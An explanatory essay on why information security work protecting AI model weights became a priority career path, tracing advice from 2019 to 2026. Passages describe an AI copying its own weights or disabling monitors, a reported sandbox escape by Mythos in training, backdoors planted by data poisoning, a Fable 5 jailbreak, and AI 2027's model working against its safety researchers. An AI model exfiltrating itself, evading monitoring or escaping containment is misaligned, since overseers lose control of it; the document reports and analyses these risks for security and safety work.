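# Information security careers and AI risk: what they are worth and why they have risen in priority

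## What is being protected, and who is making the judgement

Information security is the work of preventing people or programs from reading, changing or destroying information without authorisation. Banks, hospitals and armies have employed specialists in it for decades. More recently, people trying to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have come to think that some of these specialists could do an unusual amount of good by protecting AI models, and the organisations that build them, from theft and sabotage. This was a tentative suggestion in 2019 and a leading recommendation by 2026. The nonprofit career adviser 80,000 Hours says in its guide *AI security* that this path may be the most valuable one open to someone suited to it.

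### Weights, and why they are an odd thing to guard

A large AI model consists of an architecture, which is a fairly short description of a sequence of calculations, and the model weights, an enormous list of numbers that those calculations use. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights have become useful. Engineers didn't choose these numbers and couldn't work them out by hand, but a computer stores them like any other file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

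The file is very expensive to produce. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training its Grok 4 model. The training used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 28,000 chips running for a year. A model with published weights is a better guide to the size of the finished file. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and their 2.8 trillion numbers take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A portable drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit connection, which many homes have, could transfer it in about three and a half hours.

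The two figures belong to different models, so they give only a rough sense of the contrast. An early 80,000 Hours podcast episode with the Anthropic security engineer Nova DasSarma described the same contrast in models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train but fitted into a few gigabytes and ran on a laptop. Files have grown a great deal since then, which helps defenders somewhat. Exfiltration, the security term for moving data out of the systems where its owner means it to stay, is harder to hide with a terabyte than with a gigabyte. Size also limits who can use a stolen copy. Holding a model as large as Kimi K3 in memory takes about twenty H100 chips, which would stop most individuals but not a government or a large company.

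The fullest argument for protecting weights first is in RAND (2024), a study of weight security for which the American policy research organisation interviewed 32 experts. Reproducing a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) takes chips, training data and accumulated know-how, but someone who has stolen the weights needs only the architecture, which it might be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running one cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so, at 2024 prices. A developer that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't monitor a stolen copy on a private machine or recall it, and the thief can train the safeguards out. By RAND's count, at least one model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly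 by 2024.

None of this applies to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND excluded them from its study because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can get another.

### The other assets

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief today's model but only part of the ability to build the next one. That ability also depends on algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how behind a model. These may be worth as much as the weights to a competitor with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for finding out what works, and someone who learns the results can skip much of that search.

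Insights are also much harder to guard. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, as RAND points out, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Weights are easier to protect because hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Most staff can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND's second reason for concentrating on weights is that protecting them is more feasible, which does not show that they matter more than the ideas.

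Training data is a third asset. Developers scrape much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief can often find the same material elsewhere, and tampering is a greater worry than theft. The last asset is the hardware, which includes the chips and the data centres that house them. Attackers may want the chips for their own use, or may measure a chip's power consumption or timing to infer what it is computing (a side-channel attack). The sums involved now make AI developers attractive targets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although that covers far more than the training of any one model.

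Security specialists aim to protect three things: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, so stealing a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. An attacker who slips material into the training data might breach it by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour, or a "secret loyalty", which is a lasting tendency to serve the attacker's ends. Such a breach can be worse than a theft in one respect, because the developer and its customers go on trusting the model. Availability means that the system works when authorised users need it, and an attacker can prevent this by flooding servers with traffic or cutting a data centre's power.

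Availability plays the smallest part in arguments about catastrophe, since operators can usually restore a service that has gone down. It matters more as a constraint on defence. Customers expect to reach a commercial model over the internet at any hour, so a developer cannot simply keep the weights on machines disconnected from the internet. RAND's study covers only the confidentiality of weights. It acknowledges that integrity and availability are important but does not analyse them, so its conclusions about how well defence can work do not necessarily apply to sabotage.

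### Who might attack

Attackers differ mostly in money, patience and access. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom, and they don't need to be sophisticated. The group that broke into Nvidia in 2022 appears to have included teenagers. Competitors want to avoid the expense of research. Insiders, people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage, may only need to copy files to a personal account. State attackers, meaning hacking or espionage operations that a government runs or backs, have the largest budgets and can combine every method, including recruiting insiders. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes by capability and pairs them with five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5. The newest kind of attacker is the AI system itself. A model that pursues goals its users did not intend could try to copy its own weights elsewhere or disable the software that monitors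 it. 80,000 Hours argues that such a system might have wider access than any single employee and act faster than people could intervene. It would be both the asset and the attacker, and conventional security has few precedents for that.

### The community behind the recommendation

The judgement that this work deserves priority comes mainly from two groups that share many members. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time, and then to do it. AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or loss of human control. "The community" is the usual shorthand for both groups.

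Two institutions are especially influential in it. 80,000 Hours publishes career guides, produces a podcast, runs a job board and advises people individually. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder in the area. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been a major funder of 80,000 Hours and also offers grants to security professionals who want to move into AI work.

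So agreement between the adviser and the funder that security matters is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. 80,000 Hours describes the wider AI security field as small and densely interconnected, with organisations that write papers together and sometimes share offices. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions that Dan Lahav, one of RAND's co-authors, is chief executive of a security company in this market. People who take a problem seriously tend to go and work on it, so these ties don't make the judgement wrong, but they are a reason to look at the arguments rather than count endorsements.

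80,000 Hours itself says that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on experience of security. This supports the claim that security people are scarce there, but it also means that many of those who rank the career highly are not best placed to judge what defence can achieve. RAND's interviews partly fill this gap, since the interviewees included six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. However, these experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND studied how to protect weights, not whether a given person should spend a career doing it.

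### How the community compares careers

The usual method starts with the problem. Effective altruists ask how much harm it causes or threatens (importance), how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability), and how few people and resources already go into it relative to its importance (neglectedness). In the more exact version of the method, each of these is a ratio, and the three multiply:

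good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra worker)

The first bracket is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The intermediate units cancel, leaving the quantity that someone choosing a career wants to know. Neglectedness makes small fields look attractive, because one more person enlarges a field of 100 by 1% but a field of 100,000 by only 0.001%. This is why 80,000 Hours sets aside jobs that amount to ordinary cybersecurity with AI tools, which it considers useful but much less neglected than work on the worst outcomes.

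Two further considerations turn a ranking of problems into advice for a person. Personal fit is how well that person would do the job compared with others who might do it, and it can outweigh large differences between problems. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI company hires a security engineer, and would have hired someone almost as good if she had declined. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done in the post, plus whatever the runner-up now does elsewhere. If the company would instead have left the post empty for a year, her impact would include all the work she does in the post that year.

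The formula looks more precise than it is. People who use it often have to guess all three factors, and multiplying the guesses compounds their errors. It also fits security less well than it fits distributing medicines, where each extra nurse treats roughly the same number of extra patients. Because an attacker needs only one way in, closing half of the routes to a model's weights might stop most criminals but hardly delay a state. Extra work to keep out a state might therefore achieve almost nothing until the last few routes are being closed, when it would achieve a great deal.

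For information security, the comparison depends on three factors. The first is how much of the risk of an AI catastrophe involves a security failure, such as a model being stolen, sabotaged or escaping its developer's control. The second is how much of that risk defence could remove, given how strong the attackers are and whether they have other ways of getting what they want. The third is how much one more worker adds to the defence, which depends on neglectedness, personal fit and counterfactual impact. As an invented example, if a fifth of the total risk involved security failures and good defence could remove a quarter of that, the whole field could cut the total risk by 5%, and one person would contribute a small fraction of that 5%. Because the catastrophe would be global, even that fraction might justify a career. But if the true figure for either of the first two factors were a tenth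 of the estimate, the value of every career in the field would also fall to a tenth, however good the worker.

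## How the recommendation changed from 2019 to 2026

### The failed search behind the 2019 proposal

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded protect sensitive work on AI and biology. Sixteen months later it still hadn't found one. Two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, described the search in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Writing in a personal capacity, they suggested that some people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs) should consider becoming security specialists.

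They had several explanations for the failure. Talented security people could choose from many jobs, often with large teams to manage and pay in six or seven figures. Open Philanthropy's job was unusual and would bring less prestige in the industry than a post at a large technology company. The person hired would work out which measures might deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and build a field of specialists with the same concerns. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and it was wary of giving anyone knowledge of its grantees' weak points. It also worried that grantees might feel obliged to work with its expert, despite any misgivings, because it funded them.

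This is limited evidence of a general shortage, because one employer failed to fill one unusual job, partly for reasons specific to that employer. A commenter on the post had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it about as hard as other hiring. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy wanted something closer to a security officer, who could think through new kinds of threat, including targeted attacks by states.

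Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and others to try to steal the work of leading AI projects. They thought a malicious or careless group might steal a transformative AI system and be the first to deploy it. They also thought theft would intensify races between developers, leaving less time for safety research and testing. They pointed out that even a project with a comfortable lead will invest more in safety checks if its leaders are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. They made a separate case for security in biology, where someone studying defences against pathogens may have to write down exactly the weaknesses that a weapons programme would want to know about.

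They put current demand at about 3 to 15 people, mostly in AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years, and found it "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified sharply. Even the highest of these figures is small, and if a few hundred readers had retrained at once, they would have far outnumbered the jobs.

Their advice was therefore cautious. They expected the training to be very hard, didn't know how many people would get through it, and said they were "especially wary of making strong recommendations". They suggested the switch only to people who could accept not finding a relevant job in the next couple of years, though they noted that the skills would pay well anywhere. Their best guess was that people should train in a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps in a government agency. At least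 one reader acted on this and applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

### From important organisations to AI developers

In May 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a follow-up that was almost entirely about AI. Zabel and Muehlhauser had asked a few readers to look into security, but Ladish and Heim asked the whole community to prioritise it.

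Ladish and Heim based their case on attack surface, which means all the points where an attacker might get into a system. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, had 31 authors, each of whom had a laptop and needed some access to the model. Developers also rely on a vast amount of software (the core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code), and much of it comes from outside suppliers whom an attacker could compromise instead. Ladish and Heim thought a developer could keep out ordinary criminals with difficulty, but would need an extraordinary effort to keep out a state. They wanted developers to start early, because security is hard to add to a finished system.

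Some readers doubted that any effort would be enough. One thought developers could shut out most attackers but not the best-resourced states, which can recruit insiders or go through suppliers, so treaties or deterrence would be needed against those states. The reply was that nobody yet knew, and that it was worth finding out because many plans for making AI safe depend on keeping it secure. So in 2022, even people who wanted the work to be a priority still regarded the second link in the chain, how much of the risk defence can remove, as untested.

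In January 2023, 80,000 Hours published a full career review by Jarrah Bloomfield, with contributions from Ladish. It was much broader than the 2022 post and included a short passage on AI safety. Bloomfield began with John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, who received an email warning him to change his password. A campaign aide meant to call the email illegitimate but typed "legitimate", which helped Russian intelligence obtain about 60,000 messages and leak them in the last weeks of the race. Bloomfield argued that important organisations of every kind need protection, including laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, grantmakers, government agencies and AI companies. He compared security to operations work, whose value depends on what the organisation does.

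The review also presented security as open to beginners. Bloomfield described how someone without a degree could start on an IT help desk, perhaps get a certificate, and move into security from there. He warned that many companies employ security staff mainly to satisfy regulators, and that people in those jobs often realise they are achieving very little.

Commenters on the review debated whether the community needed to train its own specialists. Bloomfield had written that someone who understands an organisation's cause can do far more good than another hire. One commenter was surprised by this and asked why the organisation couldn't hire an ordinary professional and explain its concerns. Another gave two examples of that approach going wrong. A company with altruistic aims had brought in contractors to protect its mission, and they wrote policies telling staff not to be the reason the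 company lost a sale. The head of security at a large technology company, when told what could happen if powerful AI leaked, had suggested that AI companies buy insurance. The first commenter accepted the examples but concluded that the community would need relatively few specialists, because a few people who understood the mission could advise contractors for everyone else.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took the opposite view in February 2023. He rejected the idea that hiring from the existing security industry would solve the main problems, and thought it plausible that one more good person in security would help as much as one more in alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This was a large step up from 2019, since alignment was the community's central concern. Karnofsky's main reason was that an advanced AI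 system could be valuable enough for a state to do everything in its power to steal it, and, unlike uranium, it would be easy to copy because it is software. He also thought security was the easier field to enter, because it already had a large community of potential mentors. His evidence on hiring was that he had seen AI companies struggle to find good candidates, and he gave no numbers for the comparison with alignment.

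80,000 Hours made information security a priority career path in April 2023. In *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, it ranked the work among the highest-impact paths it had researched. It argued that even careful developers of AI or biotechnology might lose their inventions to reckless people, and that poor security could contribute to unhealthy races. People at key organisations, especially AI companies, often said that security roles were very important but hard to fill, and many of them wanted staff who cared about reducing catastrophic risk. Someone who followed the advice but never found a high-impact job would still have valuable skills.

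80,000 Hours also cited a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Continued demand for these skills would make the advice safer for the person taking it, but it doesn't show that work against catastrophic risk is neglected. A fast-growing profession will also produce more candidates for AI companies to hire. The reports from those companies are more direct evidence on neglectedness, but 80,000 Hours didn't say how many people it had spoken to or how long the jobs had stayed open.

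In June 2024 the argument reached a much wider audience through *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI. He wrote about national security, with China as the main adversary. He claimed that AI developers could barely keep out amateurs and that within 12 to 24 months they would leak the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He considered algorithmic insights the more urgent thing to protect, because developers were already working out the methods for future systems, and he estimated that those methods were worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. To show how easy theft could be, he cited a US indictment of a Google employee. According to prosecutors, the man pasted Google's source files into a note-taking application, converted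 the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account, and nobody detected it at the time.

Aschenbrenner shared the earlier writers' worry about races, but he wanted a secure American lead partly to allow time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one or two months would leave none. A security expert had told him that even an all-out private effort would probably fail if stealing the weights became China's top priority, and he concluded that only something like a government project could succeed. If that's right, security matters enormously, but a security engineer at a private company can't do the most important part of it without the state. His forecast of leaks is hard to check because someone who steals an idea undetected has no reason to disclose it.

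### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

80,000 Hours had rewritten its review as the guide *AI security* by 2026. The guide opened with an AI model that was very good at breaking into computers, instead of with Podesta's email.

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said it did not plan a general release. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in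 Linux to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

Anthropic opened Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. 80,000 Hours, citing data from Mozilla, reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year.

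Some people doubted that Mythos was such a departure. Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) that some analysts thought the limited release was marketing. Researchers at the security company AISLE found that free, openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE gave those models the segments of code containing the flaws, whereas Mythos had to find the flaws among millions of lines and then prove that they were exploitable, which is harder. The AISLE result suggests that a skilled attacker could already do some of this work with free tools, but not that an unskilled one could.

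In June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous hacking abilities. The model was available for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

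Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic accepted that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and argued that withdrawing models over a narrow one would halt new releases across the industry.

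The government's motives may have been mixed. Jeremy Kahn, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026), reported that some observers saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months over military use of its models. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

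The government soon relented, clearing Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June (Fortune, 2026) and lifting the controls on 30 June. Customers regained access the next day. The Washington Examiner, in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, attributed the decision to additional safeguards, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

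80,000 Hours wrote its opening in June, while the models were still unavailable. The episode supports the case for security careers less directly than its place in the opening suggests. The government acted over a jailbreak, which can happen even when a developer guards its weights perfectly, and nobody stole anything. But the episode does show how much a thief could now gain, since someone who copied the weights of a model like Mythos would have an unrestricted tool for finding zero-days. That was a hypothetical worry in 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned automated hacking as something to investigate. Defenders can use the same abilities, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI may not help attackers more than it helps defenders.

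### Which kinds of work rose

The 2026 guide covers three kinds of work, including AI control and protecting AI from outside attackers, which was already central to earlier writers' case. AI control means building monitoring and restrictions that work even if a model is misaligned, or pursuing goals its users didn't intend. In 2023, Bloomfield had said only in general terms that security skills could help with the risks of advanced AI. 80,000 Hours now gives the subject its own section and adds the worry that a misaligned model could shape the systems that train its successors.

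The remaining area is verification, which means checking that companies and governments are keeping to rules or agreements about AI. A specialist might design packaging that reveals tampering with a chip, or a cryptographic method by which a chip proves its identity and location. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser spent part of a paragraph on a version of this idea, suggesting that rival AI projects might use cryptography to show one another how they were using their computing power. By 2026, 80,000 Hours considered verification one of the specialities with the greatest shortage of people, along with hardware and infrastructure security.

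The 2026 guide gives less attention to work outside AI. Biology had its own argument in 2019 and appeared alongside AI in the April 2023 promotion, but the 2026 guide mentions it mainly as a way a terrorist might misuse a jailbroken model. The guide also has no equivalent of Bloomfield's advice on protecting grantmakers and small nonprofits. 80,000 Hours hasn't argued that these organisations need less protection than it once thought, so it seems to have narrowed the guide's scope rather than deliberately demoted this work. Still, the guide doesn't make information security in general a top priority.

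The intended reader has also changed. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours said that newcomers needed some technical knack. In 2026 it rates the career "Recommended for those with security experience", and tells them, and people who can gain experience quickly, that it "may be your most impactful option". It reasons that security professionals can learn what they need to know about AI fairly easily, while AI specialists would need years to become good at security, and the problems are too urgent to wait. It still gives beginners a few suggestions, such as mastering one narrow subfield quickly or joining a leading research group, but it no longer suggests starting at a help desk. The recommendation is arguably weaker than in 2023 for someone with no experience, but much stronger for a senior hardware specialist.

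The commenter on Bloomfield's review had asked why organisations couldn't recruit ordinary professionals and explain the mission to them. 80,000 Hours now recommends more or less that, but it disagrees with him about how many people the field needs, since it says there are shortages across the board.

The available data support that claim only for some employers. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring in 2025 and summarised the answers in *Survey results* (2025). The leaders found it hardest to recruit good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. Security specialists weren't on the list. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence on hiring, is barely more encouraging, saying in its summary only that the field "might also need more talent to work on AI security".

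Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, and 683 of them (19%) called for information security skills. The share was 49% (314 of 645) at a group of large AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, where more postings called for security than for software engineering or research. Security wasn't one of the three most common skills in nonprofit postings, and only 6% of postings for leadership roles called for it.

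The survey and the job board could both be right if most of the demand comes from the developers, because a survey of people running safety organisations would largely miss it. But 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, so the large number of security postings partly reflects its belief that security matters, and an advertisement doesn't show how hard a job is to fill. Even so, the postings make the 2019 forecasts look low. The developers alone advertised about four times the 75 roles that Zabel and Muehlhauser had thought plausible for 2029, although some postings may be duplicates and many of the jobs wouldn't meet their definition of work focused on catastrophic risk.

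### Why the priority rose

More capable models are the best-documented cause of the change, at least for 2026, because 80,000 Hours opens with an example of one and says that security must keep up with what such models can do. Their role in the April 2023 promotion is only an inference. The promotion came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a month after it released GPT-4. At least one of these releases probably influenced the decision, but 80,000 Hours mentioned neither and argued from what future models might do.

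Nearly all of these texts mention real attacks, mostly as illustrations. Bloomfield cited the attack on Podesta, Ladish and Heim cited the Nvidia break-in, and Aschenbrenner cited the Google indictment. None of these involved the theft of a frontier model's weights, and no writer said that a particular attack had changed their mind. By 2026, some of the incidents were caused by AI models themselves. 80,000 Hours reports that Mythos escaped from an isolated test computer during training, which is a documented reason for including AI control in the guide.

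RAND's 2024 study of weight security gave people a common way to say how much protection was enough. Aschenbrenner called it the best public resource on the subject and used it to interpret Google DeepMind's security levels. SL5, one of the organisations that 80,000 Hours now suggests working with, shares its name with RAND's highest level. The spread of the framework is therefore well documented. It is a reasonable inference that the framework also raised the priority of the work, since it is easier to recruit people to meet a defined target than to address a general worry.

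80,000 Hours calls the official response to the Fable jailbreak haphazard and says it makes the need for experts in government more urgent. Such experts had more to do by the end of June. According to Axios, an executive order had by then given the administration until August to create standard tests of new models' security risks, and OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. But government attention could also lower the value of an individual career if states end up paying for security that developers would otherwise have neglected, a possibility the guide doesn't weigh.

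The last possible explanation is that a small number of people influenced one another, and their connections are documented. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours before publishing the 2019 post, and 80,000 Hours managed the form for interested readers. Zabel and Muehlhauser also thanked Ladish for his comments, and he later co-wrote the 2022 post and contributed to the 2023 review. In February 2023, two months before the promotion, Karnofsky recommended to his readers both the new review and the 2019 post, which his colleagues had written. In 2026, 80,000 Hours thanked Bloomfield for his help with the guide that replaced his own, and it named an incubator run by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a possible source of support for founders.

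The connections did not necessarily cause the change. People pass on arguments they find convincing, so the same names would recur even if each person had checked the argument carefully. But the texts of 2019 to 2023 are not independent judgements. Their central argument, that a state might steal advanced AI and that this would make both misuse and races more likely, is recognisably the one Zabel and Muehlhauser made in 2019. Aschenbrenner was somewhat further from this circle, but he had worked for the FTX Future Fund, another grantmaker in the effective altruism movement.

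## How a stolen model could lead to catastrophe

Copying a model's weights directly harms only the owner, so how much theft adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what happens afterwards. Theft could lead to catastrophe in four ways, each of which depends on several other conditions. The thief might remove the model's safeguards and use it for weapons or cyberattacks. A less careful developer might use it to build something more powerful. The original developer might lose its lead, and with it the time it could have spent on safety. Or governments might fail to agree on a pause in AI development, or to keep to one, because none of them trusts that existing models won't be stolen.

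### Weapons and cyberattacks

A thief can train out a model's safeguards and use it unobserved, so a stolen model could give dangerous help to people the developer would have refused.

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a model that strongly resists jailbreaks. One evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly good help with such weapons. The government concludes that terrorists can't do much with the model while it stays on OpenBrain's servers, but that they would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation if they got the weights.

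For something like this to happen outside fiction, the stolen model has to offer help that the thief couldn't get from an open-weight one, and the thief has to want mass harm and have everything else the attack requires. Someone with good instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory and people with the skill to work in it. Hacking has fewer such requirements. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people will be frightened by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, partly because models are improving so quickly at writing code.

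The damage from a theft also depends on when it happens. If someone had stolen Mythos while only selected companies had access to it, those companies would have lost their head start on fixing flaws. A theft a year later might have gained the thief much less, because many of the worst flaws would have been fixed. To prevent this kind of misuse, the model therefore only has to stay secure until the repairs are finished.

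But some repairs take a long time. By early December 2026, US agencies and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from this that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody planned for. He thought some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead.

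States are the attackers most capable of stealing frontier weights, and they already have other weapons and have to fear retaliation. A state might use a stolen model for spying, or to attack an enemy's power grid in a war. That would be serious, but a state has little reason to start a pandemic that would reach its own people. The danger grows if the model spreads further. Once a state has a copy, only that state's security keeps the model from terrorists, and the original developer can't improve that security.

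### A less careful developer

A rival developer could use a stolen model to write code and run experiments for a successor, and might end up with a system that pursues goals nobody intended. The stolen copy would at first behave much like the original, because its weights already reflect the original developer's training. The successor is more worrying because the thief would train it, perhaps without the test results and monitoring software that the original developer had built up around the model.

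This takes a great many chips and skilled people, so only a few governments and companies could do it, not criminals or terrorists. The argument also requires the thief to be less careful than the developer. People who make the argument usually assume this, but it isn't obviously true of every pair of rivals.

The developer's care also has to affect whether it can control advanced AI. If control turns out to be easy, a careless developer will manage it too, and if no available method works, even a careful one will fail. The theft adds risk in between, where a developer that tries hard succeeds and one that doesn't try fails. *AI 2027* has two endings that illustrate this. In the worse one, both the American and the Chinese systems turn against their makers, so it hardly matters which country was more careful. In the better one, the Americans slow down and get a system that seems to do what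 they intend, while the Chinese, who had used a stolen American model in their research, get one that doesn't.

### Losing the lead

This example uses invented numbers to show how theft affects a developer's lead. Suppose a developer finishes a model six months before its nearest rival could. It plans to spend the first three months testing the model for safety before using it to build the next one. After one month, the rival steals the weights. The rival takes another month to get the model running, then skips testing and starts building on it a month before the developer plans to.

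| | Testing done | Developer starts next model | Rival starts next model | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 3 months | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months ahead |
| Theft, developer unaware | 3 months | Month 3 | Month 2 | 1 month behind |
| Theft, developer finds out and stops testing | 1 month | Month 1 | Month 2 | 1 month ahead |
| No theft, but developer believes there was one | 1 month | Month 1 | Month 6 | 5 months ahead |

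If the developer doesn't know about the theft, it finishes its tests, and its own model is as safe as planned. But it starts on the next model believing that it is three months ahead, when it is a month behind a rival whose haste is dangerous because it has done no testing. If the developer finds out at once, it can stay a month ahead only by making the progress dangerous itself, giving up two of its three months of testing.

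Knowing about the theft is still better, because the developer has other choices. It could tighten its security, ask the government for help, or finish the tests anyway and accept second place. It might also find that the rival has too few chips to overtake it.

A false alarm reduces testing as much as a real theft does. This fits Zabel and Muehlhauser's point that confidence in security encourages leaders to invest in safety checks. So a security team is valuable partly because it can show that the weights haven't been stolen. In this example, good access records could prevent the loss of two months of testing, even if they didn't stop any attacks.

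All this assumes that the developer would have spent its lead on safety. If it had planned to use the six months to get further ahead, the theft would lose it money and prestige but wouldn't reduce the amount of testing done. It also assumes that the extra months would be useful, which they wouldn't be if the developer had no idea how to fix the problems its tests found.

The time available for testing also depends on other competitors. If a second company were already one month behind, the developer could test for only one month before losing first place, whether or not anyone stole its model.

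Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that if China steals an AI system capable of automating research, American developers will have "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". This would undermine their common justification for moving fast, which is that they must stay ahead of China. He concludes that the United States shouldn't let its companies push the frontier until they can withstand a state's attempts to steal their models. His conclusion follows only if theft is very likely and China could make good use of what it stole, but the argument does expose a weakness in the case for racing, because a lead gives developers little extra time if a rival can copy their work.

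### The theft in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a hypothetical theft of this kind month by month. In their scenario, China's leading developer, which they call DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders must therefore decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

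They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. It also launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious immediate damage, and the US and China both reposition forces around Taiwan.

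By August DeepCent is two months behind. In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company to stop using it until they know more. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause might give China the lead. In October a committee of officials and executives hears the same argument. In one ending the committee keeps Agent-4 in use, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other it slows down, and OpenBrain has a few months to build a system it has more reason to trust.

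The theft matters most for its effect on this decision. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that China is only a few months behind at that point because it stole the weights. It isn't clear how much longer OpenBrain could have paused without the theft, because the scenario puts its American competitors three to nine months behind at the outset, and they would have kept working unless the government stopped them. Lifland also said the team tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

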